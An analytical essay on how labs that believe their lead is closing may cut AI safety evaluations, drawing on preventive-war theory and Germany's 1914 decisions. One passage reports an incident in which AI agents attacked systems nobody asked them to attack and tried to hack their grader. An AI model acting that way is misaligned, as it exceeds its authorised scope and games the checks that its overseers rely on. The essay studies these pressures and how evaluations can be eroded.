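# How closing strategic windows pressure AI labs to skip safety evaluation

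## Strategic windows, leads and safety evaluations

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test new models for dangers before deciding how to use them. Testing gives rivals time to catch up, so a company or government that believes it has a lead that will soon end has a reason to cut the tests short. Political scientists have long studied the same pressure among states, mainly as a cause of war, and call the period before the lead ends a window.

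Suppose a company has just finished training a model. It believes its nearest rival is three months behind, and its testers need two more months. If it waits for them, it will have about one month in which nobody else has a model as good. If it deploys the model today, it will have three months, but it will give up the chance to act on whatever the testers would have found.

Those three months are the company's lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Leads are hard to measure. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to claims that the United States leads in AI by asking in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), a policy paper by the US AI developer on competition with China, puts US systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and calls such estimates uncertain. Two months of testing would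 use up a third of a six-month lead and all of a two-month one, so a modest error in the estimate can change the decision about testing.

A strategic window is a period in which an actor has an advantage that it expects to lose. A company that stays three months ahead year after year can test every model for two months and still be first every time. It is in a strategic window only if it thinks its lead is about to shrink, or if there is something worth doing that only the first company to get there can do. In its paper, Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest instead. Yet it also describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and warns that the chance to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months may not last long. The two positions are compatible if having a lead makes it easier to extend, and Anthropic thinks it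 does, because the best models increasingly help to build their successors.

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes a window of opportunity, a fading chance to gain by acting, from a window of vulnerability, a growing exposure to what a rival may do. One window can be both. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. While no rival has such a model, its owner can break into systems that others cannot, and can repair software at home before a rival gains the same ability. With access to the model, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Belief in a window is enough to influence an actor's behaviour, even if the window isn't real. In his lecture notes, *Military Power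 and the Causes of War* (2018), Van Evera judges that real windows are rare, though people often perceive them.

Preventive action is taken because one's relative position will probably worsen over the coming months or years, while pre-emptive action is taken because a rival seems about to act. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), distinguishes the two and traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state is losing power relative to a rising adversary and their fear of the consequences. Van Evera adds that both sides have an incentive to pre-empt, since each gains by forestalling the other, but only the declining side has an incentive to act preventively, since the rising side would rather wait.

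He cares about the distinction because it determines the remedy. Better warning can calm a state that fears an imminent attack, but not one that fears slow decline. Likewise, if the company with the new model is rushing because it has heard that its rival will launch next week, proof that no launch is coming would let the testers finish. That proof would change little if the company is rushing because its three months are running out. Writers on AI use the words more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the contest to build human-level AI, calls the whole contest a "preemption race", although the paper also includes the fear of eventual domination by a rival, which can be a preventive motive.

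### What evaluations provide and how companies can skip them

A safety evaluation tests what harm a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work, before anyone decides whether to use it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls evaluations a key tool for judging whether protections are sufficient for a given system and its deployment. The results also inform broader estimates of risk. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI estimates before deployment how likely and how severe harm would be in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

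Testers usually measure a model's capabilities first. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, recommends finding the upper limit of a dangerous ability before the developer adds safeguards, using every available tool, including further training of the model. The result shows which protections the model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties such tests to thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the risk of severe harm rises meaningfully. The company runs the tests during development and before deployment. Uplift studies are slower. One group of people gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt steps in a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much danger the model adds.

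Once the safeguards are in place, testers try to get around them. They have to repeat this work if the developer changes the safeguards or the mix of training data, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Part of the delay therefore comes from waiting for the safeguards to be built and from repeating tests after late changes to the model.

Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum includes behaviour in its definition of a safety evaluation but gives it no class of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recounts an incident that shows the need for one. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. A capability test might have shown that the agents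 could do this, and filters against malicious users would not have applied. For its model Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) before wider use inside the company.

Safety testing costs little by the industry's standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that replicating the work of two leading outside testers would cost about $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a frontier model. According to the post, people at AI labs suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1% of training costs, and said that most of it came from complexity, personnel and delay. For a company with a short lead, the delay matters most, because two months may add little to the training budget but use up two-thirds of a three-month lead.

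A company can effectively skip part of an evaluation by giving testers less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which can reduce the rigour of their work and confidence in the results. The loss is easy to overlook because, if testing ends after one week, the results can look clean even when testers would have found a dangerous ability in the sixth.

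A company in a hurry can also run fewer tests. Automated benchmarks are quick to repeat, while uplift studies need participants and adversarial testing often needs human experts. The company will be tempted to drop these slower tests first, even though they often come closest to real misuse.

A company can also lower the threshold for passing without dropping a test or moving a deadline. This year's model can then pass with a result that would have failed last year's. Outsiders can detect the change only if the company published the old threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' written commitments, lists separate provisions on when and how often to test, on drawing out a model's full capabilities, and on the conditions for halting deployment, so a company can fully meet one commitment while breaking another.

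The remaining way is to start using the model while the tests are still running. A company can do this through internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Internal deployment is enough for many strategic tasks, meaning work intended to gain or keep an advantage over a rival. Examples are military planning, cyber operations and AI research, where a model can help build the next model. For such tasks, an evaluation that ends just before public release comes too late.

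Public and internal use have diverged. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, and *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that one option under debate at the two companies is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the company would still rely on a model that its own staff consider unsafe to release. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research.

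### Closing windows and commercial haste

AI companies also hurry for ordinary business reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's announcement pushes others to release quickly, often sacrificing planned evaluations, and how quarterly pressure from investors leaves little time for safety work that takes months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when its chief executive called for slower progress.

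This kind of rush has no final deadline, because a company that launches two months late loses sales but can compete again with its next model. The market leader has already changed once. OpenAI dominated the market after launching ChatGPT in 2022, but by September 2026 Karpf was describing Anthropic as the company that was winning.

An actor facing a closing strategic window believes that a prize will disappear at a foreseeable date and be hard to win back afterwards. The largest such prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate all rivals. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner of an AI race could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. The paper warns that worries of this kind could drive "otherwise responsible actors" to cut corners. This pressure differs from commercial haste because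 a company willing to give up a quarter's revenue to finish its tests may still refuse to wait if it thinks waiting would give a rival permanent control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But in his essays he treats keeping authoritarian states from building AI first as non-negotiable. These statements are weak evidence about any particular decision, because a chief executive has good reason to present haste as a duty to the country rather than to shareholders.

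The timing of shortened tests would be better evidence. A company under window pressure should hurry more when it learns that a rival is catching up, and return to its usual schedule when it learns that its lead is longer than it thought or once the window has closed. Commercial haste should instead track product launches, funding rounds and quarterly results. But a rival's launch can cause either kind of haste, so a single case of haste after a launch is weak evidence for either explanation.

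The model's first use is also evidence of the company's motive. If the company releases it straight to paying customers, the motive is more likely sales. If the company keeps it off the market and uses it for AI research or cyber operations, immediate sales cannot explain the hurry, though faster research does lead to better products later. Outsiders can rarely read memos written before the decision, but these would settle most cases by showing whether managers had named a date after which the advantage would be gone for good.

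### Whose window

Companies, governments and military users face different rivals, so their windows may close at different times. A company measures its lead against every other developer, including those in its own country, while a government mostly worries about other states. If one American company is a month ahead of another, and both are six months ahead of any Chinese developer, the first company is short of time but the US government is not. The government loses little if both companies test for two months.

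Governments have adopted the argument for speed, which is that slowing down for safety checks does not make a country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, cites a speech in Paris by the US vice president, JD Vance, and a submission from Google to the US government. Anthropic expects that a close race with China would make governments reluctant to adopt safety policies and push companies towards releasing models without "prudent pre-deployment safety measures". It concludes that the United States should lengthen its lead, above all by tightening export controls on advanced chips.

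Military and intelligence users face different deadlines. A cyber operation depends on flaws in the target's software, and its window closes when the target repairs them, even if no rival has come any closer to building the same model. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recounts reports from 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. In the same month as those reports, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Such an order may protect the government's lead, but the company loses customers.

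## Why a closing window favours acting early

The idea that a fading advantage pushes its holder to act long predates AI. Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of growing Athenian power. Historians have since called many wars preventive, but scholars began to discuss shifts in power as a general cause of war only in the 1980s. Van Evera explains in unusual detail how such shifts could lead to war.

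He sorts windows by how fast they close and what causes them. Some close over years, because a rival's economy or army is growing faster. Others close within weeks, as when one army mobilises first and has to use its head start before its opponent catches up. The cause may be a change inside the states or a diplomatic one, such as a state briefly having more allies than usual.

The size of a window also depends on how easy attacking is. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that when attackers have the advantage, small changes in the balance of forces matter more, so states hurry their diplomacy and find preventive war more attractive. His later book gives the example of a state that has twice as many troops as its rival but will soon have only half as many. If an attacker can win with less than a two-to-one advantage, this state can conquer its rival now and will be open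 to conquest later. If an attacker needs three to one, neither state can conquer the other at either point, so there is no window. Similarly, a three-month lead in AI opens a large window only if a somewhat better model lets its owner do something that rivals cannot stop or soon copy.

### Risk, haste and mistrust

Van Evera finds signs of the preventive motive in most of the wars he surveyed. A declining state may fear both bargaining from weakness and fighting later on worse terms.

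Leaders can risk a war over a closing window even when the window is too small to justify starting one. They have less to lose if they expect their position to get worse anyway. In 1953 a US presidential study group argued that the United States' position was worsening over time and recommended a more aggressive political strategy, while admitting that it carried "a substantial risk of general war". A company's decision about testing is more like this choice than like preventive war, because its managers do not want their model to cause a disaster but can accept a larger chance of one when a window is closing.

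A closing window also leaves less time for thought. Van Evera illustrates the danger with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers had time to think. From 16 to 18 October, most of them found the case for an air attack on the Soviet missiles compelling. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine only on the 19th, and did not see the potential of a pledge not to invade Cuba, which helped to end the crisis, until the 26th. Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision on the first day might have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks".

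Japan's leaders in 1941 believed they had no such time. Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until May 1940, so Japan briefly had the stronger navy in the Pacific. American shipbuilding would end that advantage between 1942 and 1944. After the United States cut off oil exports in July 1941, Japan also had at most two years of oil left. In early September its leaders gave themselves until 10 October to decide on war. They missed the deadline, but the army chief of staff still opposed further analysis. "We can't devote four or five days to study," he said. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, thought a compromise with the United States was possible, but General Hideki Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange.

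According to Van Evera, Japan's top policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win a war against the United States and Britain. The United States alone had about ten times Japan's industrial power. In their hurry, Japan's leaders skipped the most important question. A company that cuts its tests to keep its lead can make the same mistake.

A shift in power also makes agreements less reliable. Tojo feared that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. Even a sincere offer may fail, because a rising state cannot guarantee how it will behave once it is stronger and the declining state can no longer enforce the terms.

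Rising states have reason to hide their aims until they are strong enough to be safe. In 1933, when Britain and France together spent about twice as much on defence as Germany, Hitler declared that he wanted peace. His propaganda minister later said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak. An AI developer that is catching up may likewise hide its progress, which makes it harder for the leading developer to know how long its lead will last.

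### Pre-emption and "use it or lose it"

The preventive and pre-emptive motives also differ in how much a state wants war. In Levy's account, a state with a preventive motive would demand enormous concessions to call off a war, while one that pre-empts may prefer peace but feel forced to strike. Levy classes Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 as pre-emptive and its later attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive. He thinks the pre-emptive motive is generally stronger and that a mixture of both is particularly dangerous.

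A declining state can look for allies or rebuild its own strength instead of attacking, although Levy expects great powers to be wary of relying on allies for long-term security. The less time a state has for such remedies, the more its situation resembles pre-emption. Levy also draws on psychological research finding that people will give up more to avoid a loss than to make the corresponding gain. A leader about to be overtaken may therefore take risks that a follower would not take to get ahead.

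One critic disagrees with Van Evera's claim that only one side can have a preventive motive, which is a reason to fight now because it expects to be weaker later. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Both states can believe they are losing ground if at least one of them misreads the trend, or if they measure power differently. Two AI companies could make the same mistake, each hurrying because it expects the other to overtake it.

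In the 1950s, the nuclear strategists Albert Wohlstetter, Fred Hoffman and Thomas Schelling developed the idea that war becomes more likely when the side that strikes first gains an advantage. If a country keeps its bombers on a few airfields, a surprise attack can destroy them on the ground. A commander who expects an attack is then under "use it or lose it" pressure to launch the bombers before they are destroyed. If both sides have exposed forces, each also knows that the other is under this pressure, so each side's fear of attack increases the other's.

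Van Evera thinks such mutual fear has rarely caused a war, though he considers the advantage of moving first dangerous for other reasons. The advantage can be large. On the first day of the 1967 war, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197.

A country is under less pressure to act early if its forces can survive a surprise attack. During the Cold War, Soviet missiles could have reached American bomber bases in half an hour, but warning systems gave the bombers enough time to get away. An asset that loses value over time is harder to protect. An AI lead is mostly this kind of asset because, apart from an attack on an AI project, a rival can end the lead by building an equally good model. Guarding the leader's model more closely would do little to slow that rival down.

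### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to identify every coherent and plausible reason why rational states might still fight. He argued that the lack of a higher authority to stop them is not a sufficient explanation. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once its position improves. In a later commentary on preventive war, Levy traces the formal version of this problem to Fearon and Robert Powell (2006), and describes it as one of only two or three paths to war between rational states.

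A small example shows how it works. Two states want the same territory, which is worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. The declining state is still the stronger one today. If it fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of holding the territory in both periods, and the war costs it 0.2. Fighting is therefore worth:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole territory, worth 1. In the second period its chance of winning a war will be only 0.3, and fighting would cost it 0.1. It could then secure just 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by force, so its rival has no reason to give it more. Peace is worth at most:

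1 + 0.2 = 1.2

The declining state does better by fighting now, even though both sides could gain from a different deal. Suppose war today would also cost the rising state 0.2. With a 0.2 chance of winning, it can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 from war. It could instead promise the declining state three quarters of the territory in both periods. The declining state would get 1.5 and the rising state 0.5, which is better for each than war. But in the second period the rising state would have to hand over 0.75 when the declining state could secure only 0.2 by force. The rising state would gain by breaking its promise, and the declining state can foresee this. The rising state cannot make up for this by offering more today, because even the whole territory is not enough.

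In the example, nobody fights in the second period. *Preventive War*, an online lesson from Game Theory 101, explains that the two states will settle after the shift because war would still bring losses. The declining state fights today to avoid a bad peace later, and may do so even if it expects no attack. Levy puts more weight on the danger of a later war. He says the preventive motive also depends on how fast the state is declining, how far behind it will fall, and its chance of winning now with acceptable losses.

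Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result:

- If the declining state's later chance of winning is 0.6, it can secure 0.5 in the second period, and peace is worth up to 1.5. The rising state can then prevent the war by giving up at least 0.9 of the territory today. The tipping point is a later chance of 0.5.
- If the later chance stays at 0.3 but a war today costs the declining state more than 0.4, even the bad peace is better than fighting.
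- If the declining state believes that its chance of winning today is 0.8 but the true figure is 0.65, fighting is worth only 1.1. It starts a war that leaves it worse off than the best available peace.

Van Evera judges that many, perhaps most, preventive wars were disasters for the states that started them, because the window was too small to exploit or did not exist.

AI developers can face the same commitment problem over testing. A leader might offer to spend two months on tests if the follower promises to do the same once it has an equally good model. But by the time the follower has to run its own tests, the leader has lost its lead and has little power left to enforce the promise.

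### Windows that states did not use

These mechanisms explain why a state might act early, but not how often states do. Van Evera did not test whether states facing windows fight more wars than other states, because that would have required collecting a massive amount of data. He studied three cases closely and drew most of his other examples from wars, so they cannot show how many windows closed peacefully.

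In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states take advantage of such windows. Van Evera counts him among the sceptics, together with A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who suggested in 1980 that rising states are more likely than declining ones to start wars. Diplomatic historians have also generally given such military calculations a marginal role.

Levy objects that Lebow looked more at states that had a favourable balance of power than at states that feared losing it. The objection is serious because a state that is stronger than its rival and expects to stay stronger can wait without losing its advantage. In an earlier book, Lebow had found that expected decline was a major motive for the states that provoked several international crises.

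The United States had an obvious window from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy before it could attack became widespread in these years and influenced postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first.

This ideal may have restrained American leaders, but the monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The air force had few bombs and limited means of delivering them. According to the historian David Holloway, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee in 1948 to study how effective an atomic offensive would be. It reported in May 1949 that an attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the restraint was moral and how much came from doubt that a first strike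 would work.

The years after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, in August 1949, are a better test of the theory, because the United States built up a new advantage that it expected to lose. *A "Wasting Asset"*, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, covers this period, and Van Evera bases his account on Trachtenberg's research. US defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. In late 1950 General Omar Bradley thought the United States might be in danger of losing a global war. By 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was speaking of America's "much greater power".

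American policy changed with these estimates. In 1950 and 1951 the United States planned only a mild response if the Soviet Union cut off or attacked West Berlin. From 1952 it planned to send forces to reopen the routes and to fight a general war if the city came under attack. In 1950 the military opposed fighting China if Chinese troops entered Indochina, but two years later the plan was to attack China itself.

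Some officials considered going further. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured war as a way to secure peace, and the government disowned his remarks. In a September 1953 message to Dulles, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment", but he eventually rejected the idea.

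Van Evera counts the absence of a preventive war as a failed prediction and concludes that a window of this kind can lead a state to risk war but not to start one. The finding about risk-taking is more relevant to safety testing, since a company that skips a test also accepts more risk. The United States may have become bolder simply because it was stronger, whether or not it expected to decline, but at least some officials had the coming decline in mind. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs argued for pressing American demands while atomic superiority lasted.

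Several differences may explain why Japan attacked in 1941 and the United States did not in the early 1950s. Japan's leaders expected their country to become helpless, and Tojo feared it would be a "third-class nation" within two or three years. American leaders expected to lose their superiority but remain at parity with the Soviet Union. In the two-period example, parity is just enough to make peace possible. Japan's leaders also believed that the United States would attack them later, whereas a softer Soviet policy after Stalin's death in 1953 reassured some Americans that war was avoidable.

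The two countries also had different alternatives. Van Evera considers windows less dangerous when a declining state can find allies or build up its own strength. The United States could do both, and its allies would have disapproved of a preventive war. Japan was running out of oil and saw no acceptable peaceful way to get more.

The expected harm from acting also held the United States back. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. Expected harm may restrain an AI company less, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company.

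The type of government may also matter. Randall Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever started one. His claim depends on what counts as a preventive war. Van Evera's examples include Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American attack on Iraq in 1991, the second of which he attributes partly to fear of an Iraqi nuclear arsenal.

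The two countries also differed in how closely they had examined their chances. American planners had studied what an atomic attack would achieve, and their findings were discouraging. Japan's leaders went to war without seriously asking whether they could win. Two cases cannot prove that such studies restrain leaders, and the American study was out of date by 1953, after four years of rearmament. But the two-period example shows why they might, since a state that puts its chance of winning at 0.8 has a reason to keep the peace if it checks and finds that the true figure is 0.65.

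## Germany's decision for war in 1914

Much of the theory of closing windows comes from the outbreak of war in 1914. Lieber (2007) notes in *The New History of World War I* that scholars drew several core concepts of international relations largely from this case, including the idea that the balance between attack and defence affects the risk of war. A mistake about the history of 1914 would therefore weaken the theory too.

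Germany and Austria-Hungary faced an alliance of France and Russia, to which Britain was more loosely tied. On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, in Sarajevo. Austria blamed Serbia, which had Russian support. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to back an Austrian war against Serbia, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. About 26 million people died in the war, half of them civilians.

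### Russia's army and the forecast for 1917

Under its Great Programme of 1913 and 1914, Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. It was also building railways through Poland towards the German border. The railways worried German planners, who expected to fight France and Russia together and counted on beating France while the Russian army was still assembling. Each new line would leave them less time to do so.

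Germany had partly caused the growing military threat that worried its leaders. It began building up its army after 1912, and according to Van Evera, Russia and France responded with a larger build-up. In his lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera still ranks Germany as the strongest European power of the period, ahead of Britain and Russia.

The main figures were Kaiser Wilhelm II, his chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the foreign secretary Gottlieb von Jagow, and General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff. Their statements about Russia have reached historians in different ways:

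| Date | Speaker | Statement | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1912 | Moltke, to the Kaiser and senior officers | War is unavoidable, and "the sooner the better" | Diary of an admiral who was present |
| May 1914 | Moltke, to his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad | Waiting reduces Germany's chances, because it cannot compete with Russian manpower | Conrad's memoirs |
| May 1914 | Moltke, to Jagow | Russia will finish arming in two or three years, so Germany should provoke a war soon | Jagow's recollection after the war |
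| 21 June 1914 | The Kaiser, to the banker Max Warburg | Russia's railways may be preparation for a war in 1916, and attacking may be better than waiting | Warburg's account |
| 7 July 1914 | Bethmann Hollweg, to his aide Kurt Riezler | The future belongs to Russia, which "grows and grows" | Riezler's diary |
| 18 July 1914 | Jagow, to the ambassador in London | Russia will be ready in a few years. He does not want a preventive war, but Germany should not shirk a conflict that offers itself | His own message, written at the time |
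| During the war | Bethmann Hollweg, to a Liberal politician | "in a certain sense it was a preventive war" | Report of a private conversation |

Jagow's message is the best of these sources, although he was trying to win over an ambassador who disliked German policy. Riezler's diary is more doubtful because the entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, and some historians suspect that he rewrote them. Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) relies on the diary but calls it controversial. Conrad, Jagow and Bethmann Hollweg all had reason to blame Moltke or the German army once the war had gone badly.

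These witnesses had different interests, yet most of them put the danger two or three years away. On 2 August 1914 a General Gebsattel, recording the mood of the leadership, gave the same estimate. The forecast was common in Berlin, but some who repeated it may not have believed it. Van Evera accepts that army spokesmen exaggerated the threat to benefit the army. In 1910 Jagow's predecessor, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, had admitted that if Germany did not start a war, nobody else would.

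Moltke did not get the war he wanted in 1912. That December the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia, because it could not accept another humiliation like the one over Bosnia in 1909. The Kaiser then summoned his generals and admirals. According to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), they decided to withdraw the support already promised to Austria. They also postponed any general war until Germany had carried out a huge army bill and widened the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal for its largest battleships, which would take until the summer of 1914.

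Admiral Georg von Müller, whose diary records the meeting, wrote that the result was almost nil, and the chancellor was not there. This is evidence against reading the meeting as the start of a plan, even though war came that summer.

By July 1914 German leaders also saw a window of opportunity. Because the quarrel was over Serbia, Austria was certain to fight, which it might not have done over a colony, and Germany had an excuse that might keep Britain neutral. On 8 July Bethmann Hollweg reportedly said that Germany had a chance of winning if it was fighting for Austria, rather than Austria for Germany. France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies, and Moltke remarked that Germany would "never hit it again so well".

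### The hidden deadline at Liège

The forecast gave Germany two or three years. Its war plan gave it a few days once mobilisation began.

German planners assumed that France would attack if Germany fought Russia. Germany could mobilise faster than its enemies, so its odds would be best at the start of a war. France was easier to reach than Russia and could threaten German industry sooner. Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, therefore proposed to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia.

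Schlieffen had meant to march through the southern Netherlands as well. Moltke preferred to leave the Dutch neutral, so his northern armies had to squeeze past the Belgian fortress city of Liège. The city controlled a railway junction, and the army needed the bridges and tunnels there intact. Moltke wrote before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège. He thought Germany could take the city only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts.

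German mobilisation would cause the Belgians to mobilise too, and they would then immediately strengthen those defences. Moltke's staff therefore arranged for special units of the standing army to attack immediately after the mobilisation order, long before the main army was ready. This made Germany's mobilisation order an order to attack, whereas other countries could mobilise and go on negotiating. German troops entered Luxembourg on 1 August, the day the Kaiser ordered full mobilisation.

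The army kept its plan to attack Liège secret from the government. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned of it only on 31 July. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy minister, did not know of it either, and the Kaiser may not have known. Bethmann Hollweg therefore managed the crisis for nearly all of July without fully understanding that mobilisation meant war.

In 1913 the General Staff also stopped updating its main alternative, a plan to send most of the army against Russia. Without that plan, it could fight a war that began in the Balkans only by first invading Belgium and France.

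Little time was at stake in the last week of July. Russia began its first secret preparations on 25 July, and German intelligence was sure of them two days later. Russia ordered full mobilisation on the evening of 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at one o'clock. Van Evera estimates from such intervals that a country could gain at most about two to four days by mobilising first.

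Many officials thought even this was a great deal. On 30 July Moltke warned the Austrians that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, sometimes seemed to think that Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first, but at other times he too wanted to move early. The planned surprise attack on Liège allowed less delay. On the afternoon of 29 July Berlin learned that Belgium had begun significant preparations of its own, which threatened the surprise.

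On 1 August the Kaiser tried to send the whole army east, because a telegram from London seemed to offer British neutrality if Germany left France alone. Moltke told him it could not be done. "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised," he said, and the Kaiser would end up with a disorganised mob with no supplies. The offer soon turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead.

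Van Evera notes that many observers think German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty of redirecting the army east. In 1925 Hermann von Staabs, the former head of the army's railway section, published a book arguing that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by mid-August. He was defending the reputation of his railways, and he had years to work out what Moltke would have had to arrange overnight. Even on his account, the General Staff had no such plan ready when the Kaiser asked for one.

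German troops took Liège more slowly than planned, but still in time for the advance into France. The French and British stopped them at the Marne in September.

### How far the window explains the war

Historians have debated the origins of the war for over a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) describes each consensus as "fragile and short-lived". The important disagreement for the theory of windows is over what German leaders wanted and feared.

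In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had sought to dominate Europe and bore the main responsibility for the war. His followers differ over how large a war Germany would accept. Imanuel Geiss, a moderate among them, held that Germany preferred a war against France and Russia to the existing peace, but would rather have kept the peace than fight Britain as well. Others, including the political scientist Dale Copeland, think Germany wanted war even if Britain joined.

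Van Evera's view is close to Geiss's. He thinks the German elite as a whole most wanted Austria to crush Serbia while Russia and France stood by. Its second choice was a war against Russia and France alone. He also thinks the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg preferred peace to a continental war, but the army did not, and the army prevailed.

The timing of Germany's peace efforts supports this. Berlin knew by 27 July that Russia was making military preparations. A government that dreaded a continental war should have restrained Austria at once, but Bethmann Hollweg encouraged it for two more days. A British warning reached Berlin at 9.12 p.m. on 29 July, and at about three the next morning Bethmann Hollweg asked Austria to stop at Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and accept a settlement. He seems to have changed course because he saw that Britain might fight, although Russia's partial mobilisation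 against Austria on 29 July, or the news from Belgium, could also explain it.

On 28 July, after reading Serbia's conciliatory reply to Austria's ultimatum, the Kaiser wrote that every cause of war had disappeared. He told his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, to propose that Austria halt at Belgrade. Bethmann Hollweg waited half a day and then sent Austria a much weaker proposal.

Moltke then undercut the chancellor's appeal. On the afternoon of 30 July he sent a telegram urging Austria to mobilise against Russia and promising that Germany would follow. Van Evera gives two possible explanations and does not choose between them. Moltke may have concluded with regret that Germany had to keep pace with its neighbours, which would make his telegram pre-emptive, or he may have wanted a preventive war for months and welcomed the pretext. Van Evera suspects that Moltke also confronted Bethmann Hollweg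 in person that day, but nobody recorded such a meeting.

A government can also risk war to bargain. Jarausch describes Bethmann Hollweg as taking a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the Balkans and accepting the danger of a continental one, in the hope of splitting Germany's opponents. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has long doubted that military timetables took the decision away from politicians. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on his later reassessment of 1914, one contributor argues that states compromise only when war seems close, so Germany's delay in seeking a settlement need not mean it was committed to fighting. If so, Bethmann Hollweg was using the window to bargain and left himself too little time to stop.

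According to Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, recently discovered documents show that German decision-makers consciously risked war to improve their country's deteriorating position, and that some in the military wanted war for its own sake. Herwig's *Military Doomsday Machine* also finds that small groups of men in each capital decided on war deliberately.

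Lieber goes further, arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Jack Snyder, who had helped develop the older view that officers overrated the offensive, disputed this in his and Lieber's *Correspondence* (2008).

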